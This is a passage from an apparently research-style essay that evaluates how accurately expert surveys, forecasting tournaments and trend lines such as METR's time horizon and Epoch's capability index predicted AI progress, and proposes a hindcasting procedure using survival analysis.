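These scores also depend on disputed rulings. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players at the video game StarCraft II. The reviewer at first counted the StarCraft milestone as reached, then reversed the ruling after readers pointed out that the survey had asked about the best players. The reviewer also changed the ruling on whether AI could explain its moves in a game from no to yes. The two changes moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. Also counting the history essay, as Alexander did, would raise it to 0.24. The reviewer's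 90% interval for the number of tasks managed was 7 to 15.

Alexander used three judges, so his rulings depend less on one person's opinion. But his table for the 2016 survey lists speech transcription and a video task as done, while his table for a 2022 repeat does not.

Much of the trouble came from how the questions were worded. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The experts were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by about 2022. It hadn't, but perhaps only because no major laboratory had seriously tried. If scoring requires a public result, the forecast failed, although the experts may have been right about what was feasible.

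The follow-up survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) changed the wording for this reason. In 2019 and early 2020, its respondents forecast when each milestone would be achieved and made public. The report compared how many milestones each group's probabilities implied AI would reach by 1 January 2022 with how many it judged AI to have reached.

| Survey | Expected by January 2022 | 95% interval | Reached |
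|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, so both groups passed. But the test is weak. The 2016 respondents expected about twice as many milestones as the report counted, and they would have passed with any count from one to seven.

The forecast dates for individual milestones were less accurate. AI won at poker in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 respondents' even-chance date. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on a set of Atari video games. The 2016 respondents had put the even-chance date in late 2033, and the 2019 respondents, who answered only five or six months before the announcement, still put it in 2024. A forecast can be several years off even when a lab has nearly reached the milestone. Similarly, in December 2015 Metaculus users gave a 30% chance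 to a Go result that DeepMind had already achieved.

The report and Alexander also differ on which milestones had been reached. Alexander lists four milestones from the 2016 survey as reached by the end of 2021 and the report lists two, with only poker on both lists. The 2019 survey repeated only 18 of the original milestones, which may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain why the report counts Atari as reached and Alexander does not.

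### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. When Alexander scored it in 2023, AI had reached nine milestones before the experts' median dates and none on or after them.

Part of this imbalance was unavoidable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet have missed its median date. But the experts had also given a date by which they thought each milestone had a 10% chance of being reached, and eight of the nine were reached before that date. If the experts' probabilities had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have been reached that early.

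AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began, including the poker milestone, which the experts expected in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder. That explanation does not apply to the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey. The experts' median forecasts put those five between four and ten years away. Across the whole list, the order in which the experts expected milestones correlated only weakly with the order in which AI reached them (about 0.1 to 0.2).

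Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 is predicting 2022 the first time and 2028 the second. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the 2016 answer will look much better than the 2022 answer, although the person used the same rule both times. The median predicted date actually moved three years later between the surveys, halfway between no change, as a fixed date would give, and the six years that a fixed wait would give.

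Respondents' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, respondents who were asked when AI would have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes said 2020. Those who were asked for its chance of doing so by 2026 said 50%, which implies an even-chance date six years later. A good score on one wording is therefore only modest evidence that the experts' views were reliable.

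### Recent panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

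| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Improvements in language models were behind all four misses, so the misses are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated those models would probably have been wrong on every row.

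The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. This is only limited support for trend lines, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and the result does not show how well either rule did on AI alone.

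A survey about 2025 produced more accurate forecasts of AI. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, asked people to predict benchmark scores and other figures for the end of the year. The 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which AI Digest added several weeks after the survey opened.

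| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench had not extrapolated its trend and reasoned only that the test seemed hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

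Epoch AI found the result for SWE-bench Verified slightly puzzling and doubted that faulty problems had capped the scores. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible. If no honest solution could pass the 82 problems in which its engineers found serious faults, the highest fair score was 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is below the median forecast of 88%. Respondents may have judged correctly how well systems could program but overestimated the score that was achievable on this test.

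They did worse on questions about the wider world. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. That forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly outdated. Applying the same growth to Epoch AI's corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which is still well short of the actual revenue. But respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

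The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. Respondents gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three resolved as yes, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so nobody could score that question even though it was written in advance.

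The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached around $20 billion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's valuation and the speed-up of AI research both fell behind the scenario. The research speed-up fell behind mainly because the project had revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

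The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 67% if partly correct predictions count as successes. The predictions have no stated probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether 48% is a good result, because that depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

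Grading forecasts before their deadline favours findings that progress was underestimated. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR reviewed forecasts for the end of 2026 a month after making them and found those on software engineering much too conservative. The early review is useful, but a forecast for December can be proved too low by February, while it can't be proved too high until the year ends.

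### METR's time horizon

A trend line becomes a forecast fixed in advance when somebody publishes it. In March 2025 METR introduced its time horizon, which rates systems by the length of task they can complete, and applied it to systems going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which gave the doubling time of about seven months. Only systems released after March 2025 can test that line, because METR used the earlier ones to draw it.

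The best system at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Nine months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it should grow over nine months by a factor of

2^(9/7) = 2.4

The table applies this calculation to three later systems. It uses both the original measurements and those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision with more and longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in the original measurements and 60 minutes in the revised ones.

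| System | Forecast, original version | Measured | Forecast, revised version | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 68 minutes | 94 | 73 minutes | 121 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 101 minutes | 138 | 109 minutes | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 minutes | 289 | 146 minutes | 320 |

Progress was faster than the published line on both versions, and by November the measured horizon was more than twice the forecast. But each measurement is very uncertain. On the original version, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes the forecast. On the revised version, it was 170 to 729 minutes, which does not. The measurement errors are also correlated, because all the systems attempted many of the same tasks.

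According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, METR's original report also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. Starting from 56 minutes, those rates imply between 195 and 448 minutes by November 2025, and the measured 289 falls within that range. Whether METR's trend predicted 2025 well therefore depends on which trend is meant. Most people quoted the seven-month doubling time, which was too slow, and choosing the faster one now means choosing the fitting window after seeing the result.

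In the January revision, the doubling time depended heavily on that window. METR calculated about 196 days from all systems since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023 and 89 days from those since 2024. A horizon of 16 hours is three times Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or about 1.6 doublings away.

| Systems used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | October 2026 |
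| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | April 2026 |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR evaluated that version in March 2026. The line fitted to systems since 2024 therefore predicted the crossing about a month too late, and the line fitted to systems since 2019 predicted it at least six months too late. The recent trend was more accurate, but this test covered only one crossing, forecast a few months ahead.

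One reason not to read more into this is a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a statistical model from fitting noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes the correction, which cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, all three forecasts above would move later, the earliest to mid-May. The correction also makes the trend slightly less steep, but a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, too little to explain the difference between 89 and 196 days.

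The change of tasks mattered more for some systems. Moving to the revised version raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. This made progress look faster, as Costa's audit also found. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty because they were added without rigid selection rules. It also remeasured only 14 of the original 33 systems, partly because some of the others were too far behind the best to affect the trend.

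The test is also running out of difficult tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, so "16 hours or more" could mean 17 hours or 40. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised version take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would pass a 40-hour working week in August 2026. This set of tasks could not confirm that, or distinguish continued rapid growth from a slowdown that began at 20 hours.

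The data are thin even within the test's range. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025. Each of those tasks accounts for about 7% of the results in that range, so a company that trained its systems on similar problems could raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. That reasonably supports the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, but it does not settle how fast they are growing now. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the revised data and found that all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

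One of the method's main authors similarly wrote in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The same post reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's paper. The seven-month doubling trend implied growth by a factor of only 2.4 over that period, so it was too slow even if the measurements are quite imprecise.

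### Epoch's combined index

Epoch AI's index tries to avoid the problem of a test running out of hard questions by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which gives every system a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the benchmark has a slope of 2 and the best system's capability is 0.55 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is then 75%. If capability rises by another 0.55 units a year, the expected score will be 90% after one year and 96% after two. Scores on the benchmark rise more slowly even though capability is still rising at the same rate, but the index can measure that rise using results from harder benchmarks.

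Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. They found that the capability of the best systems grew by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To see how a forecast made in September 2024 would have done, they extended the trend as of that date over the following year. It slightly underestimated progress, probably because companies then began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

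This was a hindcast, and its authors deliberately chose September 2024 as close to a worst case for the method, so a small error at that date is encouraging. But they designed the index in 2025, when they could already see the whole period. The method also estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so a result from 2025 can change the estimated capability of a system from 2023. A strict hindcast would have to refit the entire scale with only the scores and benchmarks available in September 2024.

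Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace in the historical data and found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That agrees with the faster growth in METR's time horizon from 2024. However, when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with steady growth, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The paper's own forecast, about 4.4 units by October 2028, is different because it was published before the outcome. On that trend line, the best systems should be at about 3.3 units in October 2026. A fair check has to use the scale as it stood at publication, or at least convert later scores to it, so that the forecast and the result are in the same units.

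### What selection remains

Fixing the questions in advance keeps failures in the count, but the result still depends on which questions are chosen. The experts in the 2016 survey got the total nearly right because of its mix of tasks. With twice as many tasks involving games and robots, and the same rate of success, they would have expected AI to achieve about 13 tasks and it would have achieved 11, so they would have looked too optimistic. With twice as many of the other tasks, they would have expected 14 and AI would have achieved 19, so they would have looked too pessimistic.

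People who write such lists prefer milestones that seem interesting and within reach. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* sought milestones that would matter, that respondents would easily understand and that AI could plausibly reach. These sensible criteria leave out tasks that seem hopeless and tasks nobody has thought of yet. Leaving out the hopeless ones makes forecasters look worse. If Grace had added 32 tasks that the experts gave a 1% chance, and AI had managed none of them, the experts' Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.11. Scores from lists of different difficulty are therefore not comparable.

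*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a list that partly addresses this problem. In each of five areas, the list's writer named one task that they estimated AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks. The list cannot consist entirely of easy targets, but one person chose both the areas and the tasks.

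Published trends are selected in a different way, because people are more likely to notice a trend that looks regular. Suppose researchers track 40 measures of AI progress, of which 10 are truly steady and 30 are erratic. Over a few years, nine of the steady measures and six of the erratic ones happen to follow a straight line, and the researchers publish forecasts for those 15. Six of the forecasts, or 40%, would be unreliable because they come from erratic measures, even though the researchers fixed all 15 in advance.

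## How can a retrospective study avoid these errors?

Researchers can avoid waiting years for new forecasts to resolve by making hindcasts for an old list of milestones. To keep known outcomes from influencing the result, they have to make nearly all their decisions before collecting any later scores.

### A procedure

1. Start from a dated list of milestones or metrics that predates the outcomes, and use all of it or a random sample. This sampling frame prevents selection on the outcome, because its compiler could not have known which trends would succeed, fail or become famous.
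2. Write down the metric, scale, fitting window and threshold for each case, and one forecasting rule for all of them. Publishing this plan with a date guards against post hoc metric choice.
3. Freeze the information set at the date of the list, for thresholds as well as scores. A hindcast from 2012 cannot use the human error rate on ImageNet, which dates from 2014. Without this step, the rule gets the benefit of later knowledge.
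4. Keep every case until the end, including trends that never crossed and tests that researchers abandoned. Dropping them would bring back survivorship bias.
5. State a probability that each crossing will happen by a given date, and compare the Brier score with that of a simple baseline, such as the share of milestones that machines reached in earlier cases. Without a baseline, a score like the experts' 0.21 in the 2016 survey can look better than it is.
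6. Report every metric, scale and rule tried, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. Akhtar and colleagues did this for their saturation index. When they compared the top three systems on each benchmark instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.
7. Hide the outcomes from the people making judgements, where possible, to limit hindsight bias. A statistician could choose the forecasting rule from unlabelled series that all stop at the same date, without knowing which one is Go. Whoever decides whether a milestone was reached should not see the forecasts.

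Freezing the information set is especially hard when the forecaster is a language model, because the model may remember outcomes from its training. *Hindcast* (2026) replays questions from resolved prediction markets and limits every search to an archive as it was on a chosen past date. The model also answers without the archive, which helps show how much of its forecast comes from memory. Researchers can rule out memory by repeating the procedure on markets that resolve after the model's release.

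### A list from 2017

One possible sampling frame is *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. It collects problems in AI, metrics for each problem and the scores that programs had achieved. The project has been inactive since 2017, which helps because nobody has removed the failures. An earlier copy of the page, Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, lists 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 scores as of 9 September 2017.

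| Status in September 2017 | Atari video games | All other metrics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 46 | 16 | 62 |
| Not solved | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| Question mark | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Total | 58 | 76 | 134 |

A study starting on that date should leave out the 62 solved metrics, because it was too late to forecast when they would be solved. The 33 unsolved ones, which include translation, school science exams and answering questions about pictures, are the natural cases to follow. For the 39 with a question mark, the analyst would first have to find out whether a threshold existed in 2017 and whether a program had already reached it.

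The list is not a random sample of AI problems. EFF said at the launch that it had taken data from blog posts, websites that followed particular subfields, and review articles, and had searched research papers only to fill gaps. Its sources included the Swedish chess ratings and Grace's study of six kinds of algorithm. A test was therefore more likely to be listed if somebody had already thought its progress worth recording.

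The list also provides little data on problems that nobody had learned to measure. Of the 58 problems, 34 had no metric. Eleven of the 58 concerned safety, and only one of those, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, had any metrics. If problems without metrics tend to be harder, a study of the 33 unsolved metrics will overestimate how often machines reach milestones in general.

The scores need checking too. The ImageNet table gives 7.4% as the error rate for 2014, although the best program had reached 6.7%. It omits Microsoft's 4.94% in early 2015, and its first score below the human 5.1% is labelled "withdrawn". An analyst would conclude that programs first beat the human score in April 2015 if that entry counts, or in December if it doesn't. In the chess table, Deep Blue's rating of 2725 comes from the question-and-answer site Quora and is listed between Swedish ratings of 2337 and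 2418. An analyst who fitted a line through all three would mistake a change of source for a jump in ability.

Eckersley and Nasser acknowledge that for roughly the first 100 scores, they did not carefully check which draft of a paper first reported the result, so some of those dates may be off by the time between drafts.

Because the list stops in 2017, the analyst has to find later scores elsewhere, which will be easier for famous tests. She should search equally hard for every metric and record the date of the latest result she finds for each. Otherwise she could miss a score that crossed the threshold on an obscure test and conclude that progress had stalled.

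Reports from AI developers could supply a more recent frame. Akhtar and colleagues searched reports going back to January 2022. An analyst could follow every benchmark in the 2022 reports, whether or not developers kept using it. This list would have its own bias, since a company probably prefers to report tests on which its system does well.

### Trends that have not crossed yet

Some trends on any such list will still be below their thresholds when the study ends. The experts consulted for the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* gave high priority to validating "partially unresolved" forecasts, and these censored cases are a large part of that problem. Medical statisticians use survival analysis to handle a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

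Suppose an analyst follows ten trends for ten years. Four cross their thresholds, in years 2, 3, 5 and 8. Researchers abandon three in year 4, and the last three reach year 10 without crossing. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier method. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains it step by step. At each crossing, the analyst calculates the share of trends still under observation that did not cross, then multiplies these shares together.

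| Year | Event | Trends under observation | Share that did not cross | Estimated chance of not having crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One crosses | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | One crosses | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | Researchers abandon three | 8 | 8/8 | 80% |
| 5 | One crosses | 5 | 4/5 | 64% |
| 8 | One crosses | 4 | 3/4 | 48% |
| 10 | The study ends | 3 | 3/3 | 48% |

The estimated chance of crossing by year 10 is therefore 100% − 48%, or 52%. The abandoned trends count for as long as somebody was following them, and after that the method assumes that they would have done as well as the rest. Of the five trends left after year 4, two crossed, or 40%. Applying that rate to the three abandoned trends adds 1.2 crossings to the four observed:

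(4 + 1.2) / 10 = 52%

Other assumptions about those three trends give very different answers.

| Treatment of the abandoned trends | Chance of crossing by year 10 |
|---|---|
| All three would have crossed | 70% |
| Leave them out of the sample | 57% |
| Same prospects as the trends still followed (Kaplan–Meier) | 52% |
| Half those prospects | 46% |
| None would have crossed | 40% |

An analyst who studied only the four trends that crossed would get 100%, further from the truth than any of these estimates. Ten trends are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the Kaplan–Meier assumption is right, the 95% interval around 52% runs from about 20% to nearly 90%.

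### Why did researchers give up?

The Kaplan–Meier method works only if the reason a case leaves the study is unrelated to its prospects. That is probably true of a trend that drops out because the analyst's funding ended in year 4, but not of one that drops out because progress has stalled, as in Fortner's account of speech recognition. If researchers mostly abandon trends with poor prospects, the 52% estimate is too high.

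Researchers may also stop using a test because it has become too easy. Suppose the organisers of a contest replace its test with a harder one when the winning score is 78 and the threshold is 80. That trend was much more likely than most to reach its threshold, so treating it as average makes the estimate too low. The analyst has no reason to assume that the errors from the two kinds of abandonment cancel out, so she should record why researchers left each test and show the result under several assumptions, as in the table above.

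More data on the crossing dates would not show which assumption is right. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption untestable, because nobody can observe when a patient who died of one cause would otherwise have died of another. Similarly, nobody can observe when a program would have crossed if researchers had kept working on the test.

Medical statisticians often handle this by treating the other event as a competing risk, meaning one that prevents the event of interest or changes its probability. Satagopan and colleagues use the example of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that can lead to blood cancer. One patient was alive without blood cancer after 509 months, and another died without it after 522. The Kaplan–Meier method treats these two patients the same way, although only the first could still develop the cancer. *Pitfalls and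 perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* warns that, when there are competing risks, the method overestimates how often an event occurs.

The competing-risk calculation multiplies the chance of crossing in a given year by the share of trends that have neither crossed nor been abandoned before then. In year 5 that is 1/5 × 5/10, or 10%. Each of the four crossings adds 10 percentage points, for a total of 40%.

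For AI milestones, this 40% is the chance that a trend crosses before researchers abandon the test, which is not quite what most planners want to know. Unlike death, which rules out a later cancer, abandoning a test doesn't stop machines from becoming able to pass it. An analyst can sometimes find out whether they have by running a current system on the old test. A pass would show that the crossing has already happened, and running older systems could narrow down the date. She would have to check that the systems had not memorized the answers, as OpenAI found they had for some SWE-bench Verified problems.

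### Studies that come close

Lafond and colleagues followed several of these steps when they predicted costs from cumulative production. They applied one rule to every product, normally used only five yearly changes for each forecast, and made every forecast the data allowed. They also compared their rule with the simpler assumption that costs change by a constant percentage each year. The two did about equally well. Production of most products had grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, so cumulative production gave little information beyond the date.

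Forecasts for the same product are not independent, because one made in 1990 shares most of its data with one made in 1991. Lafond and colleagues allowed for this by simulating many datasets like their own and repeating the analysis on each, which showed how much the results could vary by chance.

Their hindcasts used later production figures, so the information set was not fully frozen. They also chose to model yearly changes in cost, rather than its level, partly because of tests on the same data. Using one model for every product limited how much this choice could make the results look better. The study had no thresholds, so it could not test forecasts of crossing them. M'Hamdi and Jeong's test on electronic components came closer to doing so, but their sample excluded capabilities that had changed too little.

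*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* includes censored cases, which are conjectures that remain open. AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. A Kaplan–Meier estimate gave a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of all conjectures would still be open a century after they were proposed.

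AI Impacts limits this result to conjectures that people remember as notable, and warns of biases. A conjecture proved within a month has little time to become famous, so the list may contain too few quick proofs. The conjectures still open in 2014 are a fairer test, because the list predates their outcomes. If the half-life is right and the chance of a proof stays constant, mathematicians should have resolved about 4% of them by 2020.

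### What better design cannot fix

Even a carefully designed study may have few independent cases. Of EFF's 33 unsolved metrics, 12 are Atari games, and one game, *Pitfall!*, appears twice under different spellings. Two more are different ways of scoring the same reading test. Costa found a similar concentration in recent evidence, much of which came from METR.

Removing duplicates helps, but different trends can also share a cause. Cheaper computing and deep neural networks improved programs for Go, photographs and speech within a few years of each other. A forecaster who failed to expect this would probably have been wrong about all three. If every pair of forecast errors has a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases provide as much information about the average error as

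*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 33 metrics are worth about 4.5 independent cases, and 1,000 metrics would be worth only 5. The analyst would learn more by adding lists from other decades, when different technologies were driving progress, but few such lists exist.

She would also have to judge whether old milestones resemble future ones. Most of EFF's metrics came from short, self-contained tasks such as naming a picture or answering a question. METR now measures systems on tasks that take people hours, and a crossing rate from the older tests may not apply to these. She can check whether her estimate holds in later years by fitting it to 2017 through 2021 and testing it on the years since. But a good result would show only that the rate had been stable until now, and the rate could still change. If all ten trends in the example had moved twice as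 fast, the estimated chance of crossing would have reached 52% by year 4 instead of year 8.
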